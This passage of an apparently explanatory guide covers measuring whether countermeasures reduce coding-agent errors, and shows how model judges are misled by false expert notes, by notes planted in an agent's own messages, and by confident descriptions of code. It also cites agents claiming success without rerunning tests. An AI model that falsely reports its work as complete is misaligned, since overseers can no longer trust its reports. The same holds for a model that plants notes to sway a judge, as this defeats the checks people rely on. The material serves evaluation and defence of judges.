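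A team that runs 50 sessions a week would need eight weeks to test whether a correction had halved the 20% rate. Testing whether it had halved the 1.8% rate of severe cases would take two years, and the team would probably change models before then. Going 100 sessions without a severe case would prove little, because there is a 16% chance of that even if the rate stays at 1.8%.

A single team can nevertheless learn from its own logs which errors occur, whether the agent ran the tests after its last edit, and what a gate blocked. It can then review the blocked work to see how often the block was justified. If the team can reproduce an error almost at will, a very small experiment may be enough to test a fix. When the error occurs in all four runs without the fix and in none of the four with it, chance alone would produce a split that extreme only about 3% of the time.

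A team can't tell from the logs whether a rule made a rare, serious error less frequent, or whether the rule would help another team using another model. For rare errors, it might do better to measure a more common behaviour that leads to them, such as claiming success without running a test after the last edit. A fall in such claims would be encouraging, though the serious errors might not fall with them.

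### When the judge makes mistakes

These sample sizes assume that someone knows the true outcome of every session. Suppose a model judge flags 90% of false completions and 5% of the other sessions. True rates of 20% and 10% would then appear as 22% and 13.5%, and each group would need about 310 sessions instead of 200. If the true rates were 1.8% and 0.9%, most flags would be wrong, the measured rates would be 6.5% and 5.8%, and each group would need about 15,500 sessions.

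Extra sessions help only if the judge makes the same mistakes in both groups. The judge in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study was lenient, and a template that makes reports look more thorough might make such a judge even more lenient. The template would then seem to work even if the agent did nothing differently.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge resists appearances when it has tools and can check the work itself. The study used four models and five sets of tasks, including programming tasks. Each judge could read the full record of an agent's run, inspect the resulting files or database, and run code where the task allowed it. It judged each run three times, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers then repeated the process with one added sentence, which said that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached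 the opposite verdict.

In one run, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge found all 200 and passed the run. When it also had the note, it again found all 200 and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it deferred to the expert and failed the run.

On average across the five sets of tasks, the note overturned 17% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts and 40% of Claude Opus 4.7's, with the other two judges in between. The 40% is evidently the source of the abstract's "up to 40%", but individual combinations of judge and task set ranged from 3% to 77%. Opus was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate when the note contradicted its correct verdicts:

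| Judge | Accuracy without a note | When notes contradict only correct verdicts | When notes contradict all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |

The last column is higher because a note that contradicts a wrong verdict can correct it.

On SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark closest to ordinary coding work, the false note overturned 3% of Sonnet's correct verdicts and 37% of Opus's. Sonnet had also produced the work under review there, so favouritism towards its own work may explain some of its resistance. False notes of success did more damage on this benchmark than false notes of failure, turning 36% of correct rejections into approvals, an error that would make a useless countermeasure look effective.

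Telling the judge to investigate more thoroughly may not help. The two Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often in runs where they investigated longer. In 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's, the judge reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. A panel of three models, including Opus 4.7, made this classification.

Even a remark from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the run overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average. In a related test with Sonnet, a note claimed that a failed run contained every error on a list. When the note was in the judge's instructions, the judge accepted 77% of the errors it had not previously found. It accepted 43% when the note appeared in the transcript as one of the agent's own messages. An agent's confident claim of success may influence a judge similarly, though Brown and colleagues did not test that.

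### What helps a judge

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies with Sonnet. A good remedy would reduce the harmful reversals and keep the helpful ones, where the note had corrected a wrong verdict.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One line warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable | 5% | 12% |
| Advice drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
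| A checklist that requires evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| A second pass that overturns a "fail" if it cites no specific failure | 16% | 29% |

The one-line warning worked best against harmful reversals, but the people who wrote it knew what kind of note the judge would face. Brown and colleagues argue against making judges ignore all outside information, because in about a third of the helpful reversals the note led the judge to make a useful new check. That concern is reasonable for everyday reviewing, but in a comparison of two groups it is simpler to keep earlier verdicts, and any sign of which sessions had the countermeasure, out of the judge's prompt. The judge can also decide whether the work is complete without seeing the agent's final message, and a program can then compare the judge's decision with that message.

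When a judge chooses between two pieces of code, their order can also affect the choice. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave three judges pairs of answers to programming problems, one correct and one incorrect. They also tried adding a short description to the first answer and a contrasting one to the second, without changing the code. The results below are for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model trained for programming, on pairs of complete solutions.

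| Description of the first answer | Accuracy when the correct answer came first | Accuracy when it came second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 44% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 93% | 8% |
| Extended, highly detailed | 30% | 72% |

With the "confident" description, the judge chose the first answer about 92% of the time, whether or not it was correct. The "detailed" description made the judge less likely to choose the first answer, although people often assume that judges favour length. The test varied only the description, so it does not show how judges react to answers that are actually longer.

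Position preference also differed between models. Without descriptions, Qwen3-4B did better when the correct answer came second (75% against 68%). The third judge, a commercial GPT model, was tested only with the correct answer first. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 70% when that answer was described as detailed.

Zhao and colleagues recommend running each comparison in both orders, repeating it, and using tests or human review where the verdicts disagree. They did not test how much this improves the final decisions. Running both orders can reveal that a judge's verdicts depend on position, but it can't make a weak judge accurate. Without descriptions, Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy averaged 53% over the two orders, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

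Consistency across repeated runs can be misleading. On the same task, Qwen2.5-Coder gave the same verdict twice in only 59% of cases without descriptions, but in 86% with the "confident" description. It became more consistent because it was following the description. Missing verdicts can also distort a result. Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict in only 44% of cases, and the accuracy figures leave out the rest.

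### Checking the outcome with people

The supervising program in Zavattari and colleagues' study used a fixed rule rather than a language model, and was given the identity of the item the user meant. One version labelled the original failures. A second version applied the same rule to new tasks but monitored only some of them, as a busy supervisor might. People also checked both versions.

The correction altered Qwen2.5-3B's internal activity when that activity indicated the model understood a request but was about to ask anyway. Failures, counting the tasks the program did not watch, fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16 in the three sets of 200. An independent annotator then judged 60 shuffled episodes without knowing which came from the corrected model. The need to step in fell by 81% according to the annotator and by 87% according to the program on the same episodes.

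The researchers disclosed that the independent annotator had pressed the wrong key for three of the 60 verdicts. Correcting those entries raised Cohen's kappa from 0.791 to 0.921. When people recheck only the verdicts that disagree with the program, corrections can only raise agreement, so the uncorrected figure is the more cautious one to use.

The other annotator was the first author. In a separate check of the program's verdicts, this annotator could see episode names that gave away the right answer, but reports not noticing them. Zavattari and colleagues give these verdicts less weight and hid the answers in later checks.

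Human reviewers confirmed the individual verdicts and the fall in interventions, but not the study's headline score, which combines the burden of monitoring with that of intervening. That score was unstable in samples of 30 episodes. All the remaining disagreements between the reviewers and the rule involved questions that offered the user a spurious option. The rule could not detect this flaw because it accepts any question about an ambiguous request, however poor.

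This is a good way to check an outcome, although the experiment used small models choosing among three items and did not involve coding agents.

### A checklist for a claimed improvement

1. Did the same model attempt the same tasks with and without the countermeasure, or did chance decide which sessions had it?
2. How many errors occurred without it? Detecting a halving with 80% power usually takes about 40.
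3. Did anyone check the work itself, using evidence that neither the agent nor the countermeasure controlled?
4. If a model judged the outcome, did it know which sessions had the countermeasure, and how often did people agree with it?
5. How much correct work did the countermeasure block, and how much time and money did it add?
6. Did the comparison group have the same budget and the same chance to repair its work?
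7. Did the researchers choose the measure of success before they saw the results, and did they account for missing sessions and verdicts?
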